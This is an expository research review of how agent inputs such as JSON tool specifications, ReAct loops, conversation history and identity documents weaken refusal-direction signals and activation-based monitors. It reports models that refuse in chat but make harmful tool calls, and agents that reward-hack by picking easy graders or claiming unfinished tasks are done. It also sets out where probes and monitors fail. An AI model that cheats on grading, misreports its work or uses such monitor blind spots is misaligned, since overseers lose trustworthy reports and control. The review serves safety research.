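A tool specification tells the model what a tool does, but it also puts a block of structured data in the input. Pan and colleagues varied the meaning and the format separately. To change the format, they rewrote each specification as a few lines of plain text that gave the tool's name, its arguments and a description of each, and dropped the braces, nesting, type declarations and markers for required fields. To remove the meaning, they kept the JSON structure but replaced names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense words of about the same length.

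| Tool specifications | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same content in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

With plain-text specifications, AUROC was within 0.02 of its value with no specifications at all. So the model can read about dangerous tools with little loss of separation, as long as the description isn't in JSON. The nonsense words changed AUROC by at most 0.036, and in Qwen they lowered it. (Pan and colleagues use the plain-text format in a safeguard called SafeKeep.)

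The conversion changes several things at once, including the text's length and type information, so the experiment doesn't show whether the braces, the reserved field names or the overall resemblance to training data matters most.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat JSON specifications as a cue to act, which then weakens refusal. Evidence from Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, complicates this. They removed parts of a scaffold and measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its answer to an ordinary coding request with a tool call. The average probability was 0.85 with the full scaffold, less than one in a million without the template that shows how to format a call, and 0.95 without the tool specifications.

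The specifications mainly made the model's decision to call a tool depend on the request. When the user asked the model to discuss code instead of writing it, the probability of a call was 0.004 with the full scaffold and 0.41 without the specifications. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the call format is part of the tool-use instructions, which reduced AUROC much less than the specifications did. If a stronger tendency to call tools fully explained the drop in AUROC, the instructions should have caused most of it. But Gong and colleagues used harmless coding tasks, and the effect on harmful requests may differ.

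A required output format can weaken refusal even without tools. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge that it usually refuses when they are open-ended. When the questions were multiple-choice, the probability that the answer began like a refusal was about 0.5. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to 0.05, but a sentence that merely introduced the multiple-choice task had little effect.

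The activations also differed, with a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions and below 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for benign text. Switching off ten attention heads that help produce the answer letter raised the probability of refusal from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Tool calls also have a fixed format, so producing one may compete with refusing in a similar way. In Qwen3-8B, however, the shift in activations was much weaker, and switching off the heads didn't restore refusal.

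### The Schema Direction

To study the effect of JSON inside the model, Pan and colleagues defined the *Schema Direction*. At each layer, it is the average activation with JSON specifications minus the average with the same specifications in plain text:

R_c = average over requests in class c of (h_JSON − h_text)

They computed it at the last input token, separately for harmful and benign requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful version had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction at every layer, so JSON lowered the refusal scores of harmful requests throughout the model. The benign version's similarity was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones.

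With these two vectors, we can tell a common shift from a loss of separation. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, then

change in the gap between the classes = r·(R_harmful − R_benign)

In the later layers, the harmful term is negative and the benign term is positive, so the classes move towards each other. In the early layers, both terms are negative, so part of the change is a shift that both classes share.

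The effect was still there when the model began to answer. With plain-text specifications, harmful requests scored well above benign ones at the first generated token, especially in later layers. With JSON specifications, the harmful requests' scores fell towards the benign ones. The gap between the classes shrank, so an equal shift in both classes' scores can't explain the effect.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the change in activations affects behaviour. They left the JSON in the input and, while Llama-3.1-8B responded to harmful agent requests, subtracted a multiple of the harmful Schema Direction from its activations at the layer where the chat direction worked best.

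| Steering strength | Refusal | Harmful tool call | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At strength 4, the model refused 47.5% of the requests and seldom produced malformed output. At strength 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but mainly because the output stopped making sense. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a sample of about 40 requests. At that size, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate at strength 4 would run from roughly 32% to 63%.

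The result shows that intervening on this direction can bring back refusals, but missing controls limit what we can conclude about JSON. The researchers used random directions as a baseline for cosine similarity but don't report steering with them. They also don't report steering on benign requests, so we can't tell whether the model became better at recognising harm or just refused more requests of all kinds.

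The Schema Direction points partly away from the refusal direction, so subtracting it also adds some of the refusal direction, which we already know can cause refusals. One could remove that component from the Schema Direction and subtract the rest. If refusals still rose, JSON would have an effect on behaviour beyond its effect through the refusal direction.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

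In Llama-3.1-8B, the agent's input reduced refusals of harmful requests from 58% to 3%. Stronger models also show a gap between chat and tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models on 1,500 scenarios in a simulated financial environment and found that they never broke the rules in text but did so in up to 85% of cases once they had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that six frontier models refused harmful requests in text but still attempted forbidden tool calls.

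*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools. It rose by 12.6 percentage points for GLM-5V-Turbo, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. These studies measured only behaviour, so the evidence about activations still comes from open-weight models.

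*Behavior Beyond Text* measured both. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set presented the same request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus wording that pressured the model to comply. The researchers used fixed rules to check each tool call for any of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data. The scaffold was minimal, with five tools per domain and no memory or action loop.

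The main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call in the matching version with tools. Without the extra pressure, this share ranged from 10% to 52% across models. Command R 7B's 10% reflects how rarely it used tools and is weak evidence of good judgement. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

A model can refuse in text and call the tool in the same response. In one healthcare example, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it couldn't retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, but still called the tool with protected information included.

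The researchers computed a refusal direction from chat and measured scores along it just before each model's first output token. Scores dropped in four of the five models, as mentioned earlier, and a lower score predicted an unsafe call in all five. In Llama-3.1-70B, tools hardly changed the average score, but the score predicted unsafe calls better than in any of the other four models, with an AUROC of 0.86. A signal can therefore distinguish safe from unsafe runs even when its average doesn't drop enough to explain why tools make the model less safe.

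### Restoring the signal

To find out whether the lower score causes unsafe calls, the researchers overwrote it during the tool run with the score from the matching chat prompt. They did this at one layer and left the rest of the activation alone. The table shows how many of the original unsafe calls then disappeared, either because the model made a safe call or because it made none. (The two parts don't always add up to the total because of rounding.)

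| Model | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools | AUROC for predicting unsafe calls | Unsafe calls that disappear | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 29% |

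In four of the models, at least two-thirds of the unsafe calls remained. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. So restoring the score made calls less frequent but did little to make them safer.

Gong and colleagues offer a possible reason. They compared activations on coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and took the average difference. Adding this *tool-call vector* to Qwen3-8B's activations at the last input token made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests. They found similar vectors in six other models. The decision to call a tool thus has its own direction in the activations, and raising the refusal score may affect that decision without changing the choice of tool or arguments. Measuring the angle between the tool-call vector and the refusal direction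 in the same model would help test this. If they were nearly opposite, adding the refusal direction would amount to subtracting the tool-call vector.

Steering results suggest the same thing. *Behavior Beyond Text* added the refusal direction on both harmful and benign requests, a comparison missing from Pan and colleagues' steering test. In Llama-3.1-70B, a steering strength that cut unsafe calls from 52% to 2% also cut tool use on benign requests from 93% to 12%. Weaker steering sometimes did better. In Mistral-7B, it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% and left benign tool use unchanged.

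The patching results also depend on how well the extracted direction represents refusal. Removing a real refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but removing the extracted one made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In Gemma, adding it to benign chat prompts also caused almost no refusals. Gemma's 90% is therefore weak evidence that patching restores refusal. A large change along almost any direction might stop a model from writing valid tool calls, and the study reports random-direction controls for removal but not for patching.

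Llama-3.1-70B's results are hard to compare with one another because its rate of unsafe calls without any intervention ranges from 29% to 61% across the experiments. And since tools didn't lower its average score, restoring the chat score could hardly have had a large effect.

### How much the weaker signal explains

These two studies complement each other fairly well. Pan and colleagues kept the request fixed, so they can attribute the change in activations to the scaffold, but they don't report whether the requests with the lowest scores were the ones the model carried out. *Behavior Beyond Text* links scores to individual calls, but its tool prompts name specific tools and its chat prompts don't, so tool access and wording changed together.

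Rodríguez and colleagues help with that second problem. They kept the original request and added tools to the input while still telling the model to answer in ordinary prose. With a system prompt that didn't tell the model to call tools, adding them lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. An agent-style system prompt without tools had only small and inconsistent effects.

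So far, the weaker signal appears to explain only a limited part of the unsafe behaviour. Patching removed 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in the four models other than Gemma, far less than AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86 might suggest. A score can predict an action well because both depend on something else, such as how the model has interpreted the request.

These percentages could be too low. The researchers patched one direction at one layer, more than 80% of the way through each model, by which point much of the decision may already have been made. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, which fall into groups such as safety refusals and refusals for lack of ability. Restoring the score on one direction would leave any other refusal signals unchanged.

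Part of the explanation may also be that models need a stronger signal to refuse when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found that, for requests with equal scores along the harm direction, models refused less often with tools than in chat. The difference was largest for the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. In chat, five of the eight models were more likely than not to refuse even the lowest-scoring harmful requests, whereas with tools all eight were more likely than not to refuse only above a cut-off somewhere in the middle of the score range.

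This account is consistent with the one by Pan and colleagues. If JSON lowers the scores of harmful requests and the cut-off for refusal also rises, more of them fall below the cut-off. But restoring the scores wouldn't lower the cut-off, which would explain why so many unsafe calls remained after patching.

The comparison assumes that the score measures how harmful the request looks to the model, not whether the model is about to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate at the end of the input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two are clearest at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests resembled other harmful requests whether or not the model went on to accept them. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, accepted harmful requests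 looked more like accepted harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues took their scores from that last token, so part of the drop in AUROC could be a result of the model's decision to comply, rather than its cause. But the score must measure more than the decision to comply or refuse. Llama refused only 3% of harmful agent requests, so a score that showed only that decision would have had hardly any difference to detect. Yet the old direction still had an AUROC of 0.740 and the new one 0.834.

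### What follows for a monitor

A monitor based on the refusal direction flags requests with high scores, but harmful requests that end in unsafe calls tend to have lower scores than those that end safely. Suppose the threshold is 1.645, as in the earlier example, and harmful requests that end safely have an average score of 2. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 puts the average for requests that end in unsafe calls at about 0.77. The monitor would then flag 64% of the harmful requests that end safely but only 19% of those that end in unsafe calls. Flagging low scores instead wouldn't help, since most benign requests have low scores too.

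Estimating harm separately from refusal would avoid some of this. A monitor could read harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the end of the input, and raise an alarm when harmfulness is high and refusal is low. The results of Zhao and colleagues make this plausible, because the harmfulness signal survived some jailbreaks and fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. But they tested chat models. When an agent's tool specifications come before the request, they change the activations on it, so the harmfulness signal would need to be tested with the tools in place.

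The old threshold also needs checking. In seven of the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower along the harm direction with tools than in chat. The shift was no larger than shifts along typical random directions, so tools don't seem to affect the harm signal specifically. But a frozen monitor would still miss more harmful requests.

The format of tool descriptions should be tested separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, just describing the same tools in plain text instead of JSON raised the AUROC of a fixed direction from 0.740 to 0.885. If the bank's new agent software switched from plain text to JSON, the monitor's AUROC would probably fall by about as much, even with the same tools, customers and model.

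## The reason-and-act loop: steering strength and risk scores

An agent's input contains tool specifications from the start. As the agent works, the input grows to include the model's own text and the results of its actions. Many scaffolds organise this text in a format called *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model write a *thought* (free-form reasoning) and then an *action* (a command for the scaffold to carry out). The scaffold adds the result, called the *observation*, to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The bank's agent might write a thought that it needs Marta Klein's bank details, call `search_email`, receive her email, and then write another thought about whether the new account looks right. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the input, so later activations can depend on it.

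How often the model thinks varies between tasks. In question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, they let the model decide when to think. The question-answering agents often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. A monitor that pools scores over a whole run would count the repeated text several times.

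One way to test whether a direction found in chat means the same thing inside this loop is to add it to the activations and see whether behaviour changes as much as it does in chat. Another is to compute a score from the direction and see whether it still predicts what the model does.

### The half-effect dose

In a 2026 experiment that took the first approach, the researcher computed refusal directions from chat and used them to steer six open-weight models towards or away from refusing. Each model received the same 200 requests as plain chat and inside a ReAct scaffold with dummy tools, at a range of steering strengths. Two of the models were steered both ways, which gave eight pairs of dose-response curves.

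The *half-effect dose* is the steering strength at which a curve is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. In a made-up example, the dose is 10 in chat and 8 in the agent, and the curves otherwise have the same shape.

| Steering strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 73% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 88% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 18 | 98% | 99% | 1.0 |

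Testing only at strength 6 would suggest that steering works more than twice as well in the agent, while testing only at strength 18 would show no difference. A ratio of 1.5 at strength 10 could also arise if the half-effect dose were the same in both settings and the agent's curve rose 1.5 times as high.

In all five pairs that allowed the comparison, steering had a larger effect in the agent than in chat at some strengths and a smaller effect at others, so a single ratio describes the real curves even less well.

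The half-effect doses also moved in different directions. For steering towards refusal, the dose for Llama-3.1-8B rose 21%, from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6, and for Gemma-3-12B the agent's dose was 62% of the chat dose. (The units differ between models, so Qwen's larger numbers don't mean it is harder to steer.) A developer who copied a chat setting into an agent would therefore steer Llama too weakly and the other two too strongly.

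Llama's increase is the only clear one, but it is the least certain of these results because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule that leaves out the highest strengths. Two of the eight pairs don't count towards the conclusions because their half-effect doses lay outside the range in which the refusal direction separated chat from agent better than random directions did. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the ReAct prompt lacked, so the prompts differed in more than format.

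The researcher tried to forecast the shift for a new model from measurements made before the model generated any text, but the forecast failed. A planned experiment would have edited the scaffold while keeping the task information fixed, but it was not run because a preliminary check couldn't rank the possible edits. We don't know which part of the scaffold moves the half-effect dose, or how to predict the shift without measuring it. An automated AI research system ran the experiments under the researcher's direction.

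An earlier version of this work gave each model a single gain, ranging from 0.43 to 2.00, and attributed the gain mainly to the ReAct format. The current version replaces that measure because a gain depends on the steering strengths tested, and it supersedes both the old figures and the explanation based on them.

### Steering writes, monitors read

These results concern steering, which changes the activations, whereas a monitor only reads them, so any lesson for monitors is an inference. At a given strength, steering shifts a probe's score at that layer by the same amount in chat and in the agent, as adding any fixed vector does. If the half-effect dose differs between the two, the difference must come from what later layers do with the activation or from how close the model already was to refusing. We can't infer from either how a frozen probe's scores on harmful requests change.

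That equal shift also weakens the superseded version's claim that monitors still work in an agent because a chat probe still detects the added vector there. Such detection is almost guaranteed close to the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, and it is much easier than detecting a harmful request.

In the tool experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools refused less often at the same harm score. Llama's higher half-effect dose fits that pattern, but the lower doses in Qwen and Gemma don't.

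The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose that the average harmful and harmless activations differ by (1, 1), and that within each class the two entries have standard deviations of 3 and 1. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, a probe along (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.67. The best linear probe is along (1/9, 1), which gives the noisier first entry less weight and raises AUROC to 0.77. But steering along (1/9, 1) changes the first entry only one-ninth as much as the second, even though the classes differ equally in both.

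Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between class averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to that difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the model's answers as the difference between averages, when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

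The refusal direction is a difference between averages, so the dose-response curves are even weaker evidence about a trained probe. But Sadeghi and Becker used raw prompts without a chat template or scaffold, and they didn't test refusal. The size of the gap also depends on the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle between the best detecting and controlling directions of near 0 degrees for output format, but about 83 degrees for whether a model makes up answers about things that don't exist.

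Some directions do carry over between scaffolds. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) took a direction for calling tools from a scaffold with three tools and applied it to six other tools in different scaffold configurations. At one fixed strength, the direction made calls to all six tools less likely, and for five of them it worked better than a direction computed for that tool. This is good evidence that the direction isn't tied to particular tools. But with only one strength, the size of the effect is hard to interpret, for the reason shown in the table above.

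### A score for reward hacking

More direct evidence about monitors comes from a reward-hacking score that researchers first built for single answers and then used in ReAct agents. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, started with two fine-tuned copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One copy was trained on ordinary instructions and the other on answers that exploit how they are graded.

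A *sparse autoencoder*, a type of neural network, re-expressed each activation from the two copies as a small number of active features. After a further compression step, a linear classifier estimated the probability that an activation came from the hacking copy. The monitor averaged these probabilities over tokens and the last four layers, and raised an alarm when the average reached 0.5.

The classifier's labels recorded which copy had produced an activation, not whether the answer cheated, so a high score means that the model resembles one with a tendency to hack. The monitor still often agreed with GPT-4o's judgements of single answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 to 0.96 for copies trained on at least some hacking data.

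In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) then applied this score to ReAct agents. Their modified ALFWorld offers ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task is complete. They changed the tasks as well as the scaffold when they moved from single answers to agents, and they had no chat version of the same tasks for comparison. The table shows the results for copies of Qwen with different shares of reward-hacking examples in their training data.

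| Share of hacking examples | Mean reward-hacking score | Steps that choose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The copy with the highest score rarely chose the easy grader, while the 50% copy chose it more than 20 times as often. The 10% copy scored lower than the copy with no hacking data but cheated more. In Llama and Falcon, the fully hacking copies had mean scores of 0.751 and 0.999 but took no exploit actions. The threshold would also be a problem, because the Qwen copy with no hacking data had an average score of almost exactly 0.5.

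Wilhelm and Kao give a total exploit rate of 45% for the 50% copy, but this probably counts the same actions twice. The total is the sum of two categories at 22.5% each, and only a rate of 22.5% fits the 184 exploit steps in their prediction data.

### Predicting the next action

To predict whether an agent's next action would be risky, Wilhelm and Kao fitted logistic regressions to three kinds of information from the current step. The first was the reward-hacking score over the course of the thought, including its average and its trend near the end. The second was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

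H = −Σ p log p

which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. The third was context, such as the previous type of action, the number of steps so far and whether a way to cheat was available.

The two outcomes predicted in Qwen were "bad" actions, which included invalid moves and moves that undid progress, and explicit exploits. Bad actions made up 53% of next steps, and exploits made up 2.5%. The last column shows the share of each outcome that a monitor would catch by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps.

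| Outcome | Information used | AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Reward-hacking score | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | Score, entropy and context | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Reward-hacking score | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Score and entropy | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Score, entropy and context | 0.756 | 60.3% |

Adding entropy and context to the reward-hacking score clearly helped catch bad actions. Flagging 20% of steps by the score alone caught no more bad actions than flagging 20% at random. Even perfect flagging would have caught only about 38% of bad actions at that limit, because more than half of all steps led to one.

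For exploits, the benefit depends on the measure. The reward-hacking score alone did best on both measures in the table. Wilhelm and Kao put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when fewer of a monitor's highest-ranked steps are false alarms. Adding entropy raised this area from 0.134 to 0.156, but the version with context reached only 0.137. Guessing gives 0.025. Even the 67.9% comes with many false alarms, since only about 125 of roughly 1,460 flagged steps led to an exploit.

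These results also combine all the Qwen copies, so it is hard to tell whether the monitor predicts when an agent will cheat or just detects which copy is running. About three-quarters of the exploits came from the 50% copy, which accounts for only 8% of the steps. A monitor that flagged every step from that copy and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.84, higher than any in the table, without any information about when the agent cheats.

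Results within a single copy avoid this problem. For the 50% copy, the reward-hacking score alone predicted exploits with an AUROC of 0.834 at one reasoning-length limit. This suggests the score can carry information about when exploits occur, but the result covers only 39 exploits and is the best of several combinations of features and reasoning limits.

The evidence from WebShop is more limited. Wilhelm and Kao tested only the combination of score and entropy there. It predicted bad purchases with an AUROC of 0.596 in Qwen (30 cases) and 0.649 in Llama (12 cases). In Llama, it was better at predicting purchases of any kind, with an AUROC of 0.790, but a purchase is not in itself a sign of risk.

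They also steered the agents away from reward hacking in the modified ALFWorld. Steering reduced the points that agents earned without completing the task by 2.2 in the 50% copy and by 0.8 in the 5% copy, so the direction still affects behaviour inside the loop. But these selected results all use a single steering strength, so we can't tell from them whether the copies differ in their half-effect doses or in how much steering can change them.

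## Conversation history, memory and identity documents

Some of the text in an agent's input persists beyond a single task. The bank's agent may talk with a customer over many turns, look up notes from earlier weeks, and start every run with a document that describes who it is. All of this can change the model's activations on a new request. Researchers have studied conversations most closely, and a few turns of dialogue can make a probe rank false answers above true ones.

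### Probes that flip during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe to tell factual answers from false ones using Gemma-3-27B's activation on the answer token. Each input contained only a yes-or-no question, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and its answer. The model received each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".

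They summarised how well the probe did on a set of questions with a *margin score*:

margin = Σ over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose the probe scores the factual answer to a question 3 and the false one −2. The question adds the difference, 5, to the margin. If a long prompt raised both scores by 4, the question would still add 5, because a shift shared by both answers cancels out. If the scores became −1 and 2 instead, the question would add −3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe scores false answers higher than factual ones overall, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

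In the first test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions with wrong answers follow. The announcement alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from false answers to new questions, and after the samples the probe scored false answers above factual ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Yang and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they instructed a model to lie.

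Perhaps the probe had only learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that works with and without the instruction. They then tried the new probe on two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic.

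The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong. A lie detector built on this probe would tend to rate the false answers as factual just when the model starts to give them. A check with general questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since the probe still handles those well at the end of the conversation. The extra training data didn't help, so training a probe for one unusual context doesn't prepare it for others.

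Moving the probe to another layer wouldn't have helped. A probe at an early layer would have kept working under the lying instructions, but in Gemma the reversal appears around layers 24 to 26, about as soon as factuality can be read at all, and persists through the later layers. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did in the test conversations, which should have favoured the probe.

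The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may understate it. But the evidence comes from a handful of conversations. The percentages for consciousness are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests only 22 questions. The "correct" answers to some of these are disputable, though the questions about chakras are less ambiguous.

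### Playing a role and telling a story

Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. The researchers used *replay*, feeding recorded text through a model as if the exchange had just taken place. One script came from a published conversation with a different model. The probe flipped in much the same way when they repeated the consciousness conversation and Gemma wrote its own replies. A scaffold that loads an old transcript could therefore flip a probe even if another model wrote the transcript.

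Fiction moved the factuality margin much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asks for a story and the model's turn contains one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged, while one about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious moved it somewhat more. In both the stories and the conversations, the words are in the model's own turn, so the difference seems to depend on whether the model speaks as the character or tells a story about one. This explanation is only plausible, because there were just two stories and their content also differed from that of the conversations.

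Other results support this. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that it is conscious and the other that it isn't, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin on chakra questions recovered a good deal but did not rise above zero. The margin on general-fact questions fell after this correction, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

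A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. With no prior conversation, adding one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation, the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". In the consciousness conversation, the direction kept its usual effect. This reversal differs from the result of the ReAct experiments, where a scaffold could change the strength at which steering works.

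If these results carry over to agents, an identity document or a record of the agent's own messages should disturb a probe's readings more than a web page of the same length, because it gives the model a role to play. But Lampinen and colleagues tested chat without tools or memory, and studied factuality rather than harm.

### Identity documents

An *identity document* describes an agent's character, priorities and working habits, and the scaffold includes it in every run. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) studied one written for an agent called YAR, a 609-word text mostly in Russian. Vasilenko compared it with seven paraphrases and with seven documents in the same format for other agents, such as a financial analyst and a language tutor.

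Vasilenko ran each document through Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the activations over all tokens, and computed the *cosine distance* between the averages (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). A second comparison used three documents written for other agents, with YAR's exact section headings and JSON commands but different content. The table shows the average distances and includes Gemma-2-9B as a check.

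| Model and layer | Among YAR versions | YAR to other agents, same headings and commands | YAR to other agents, similar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0258 | 0.0329 |
| Llama, layer 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0182 | 0.0221 |
| Gemma, layer 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0074 | 0.0082 |
| Gemma, layer 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0074 | 0.0075 |

Meaning clearly mattered more than structure. Copying the headings and commands closed only 26% to 34% of the gap between the first and last columns in these Llama layers, and 2% to 16% in Gemma. Vasilenko gives about 15% for Llama, apparently as a share of the whole distance rather than the gap. All these figures are rough because the three agents with copied headings also have different identities from the other seven.

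For tool specifications, format mattered far more than meaning, but this is compatible with Vasilenko's finding. Pan and colleagues compared JSON with plain text, while all of Vasilenko's documents contain some JSON. They also measured how well one direction separates harmful from benign requests (the refusal signal), while Vasilenko measured the average position of a document's activations. A change of topic can move that average a long way without affecting the refusal signal, and JSON can weaken the signal without moving the average much.

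The result also depends on which tokens are used. When Vasilenko used only the last token of each document, the YAR versions were no closer to one another than to the other agents' documents (0.234 against 0.238 at layer 8). Pan and colleagues took their scores from the last token of the whole input. The identity experiments had no user request after the document, so they don't show how much of the effect carries over to the tokens that a monitor of requests would score.

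A developer also can't assume that rewording an identity document is safe. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. In Llama's layer 24, the average distance among versions of the YAR document corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, and the distance to another agent's document corresponds to about 12 degrees. Measured by angle, which is roughly proportional to the change in a probe's score, rewording has more than half the effect of replacing the agent. Vasilenko did not measure how much of the change lies along any probe's direction.

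The word "attractor" in the title refers to the idea that different wordings of an identity end up in the same region of activation space. In a control experiment, paraphrases of a much shorter document for the financial analyst also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0084 at Llama's layer 24, so paraphrases of any text probably cluster.

In another control, the distance from the centre of the YAR cluster was 0.762 for a neutral prompt, 0.268 for a scientific paper about YAR and 0.347 for one about protein folding. The YAR paper therefore closed 65% of the gap between the neutral prompt and the identity document, but the unrelated paper closed 55%. Length may explain much of this, since the first token's large activations count for far more in the average over a short prompt than over a long paper.

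### Measuring drift from the default persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a language model's activations that measures how far the model has moved from its default persona, the helpful assistant it was trained to be. They told Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and had them answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the average activation when the model answers in its default persona minus the average when it fully plays a role. The dot product of this axis with the activations in a reply, averaged over the reply's tokens, gives a score that is high for assistant-like replies.

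They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the score stayed in the assistant's usual range. It fell much further when the user described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous reply. This drift does not build up steadily, so a long history may matter less than the user's latest message, although each message also depends on the conversation so far.

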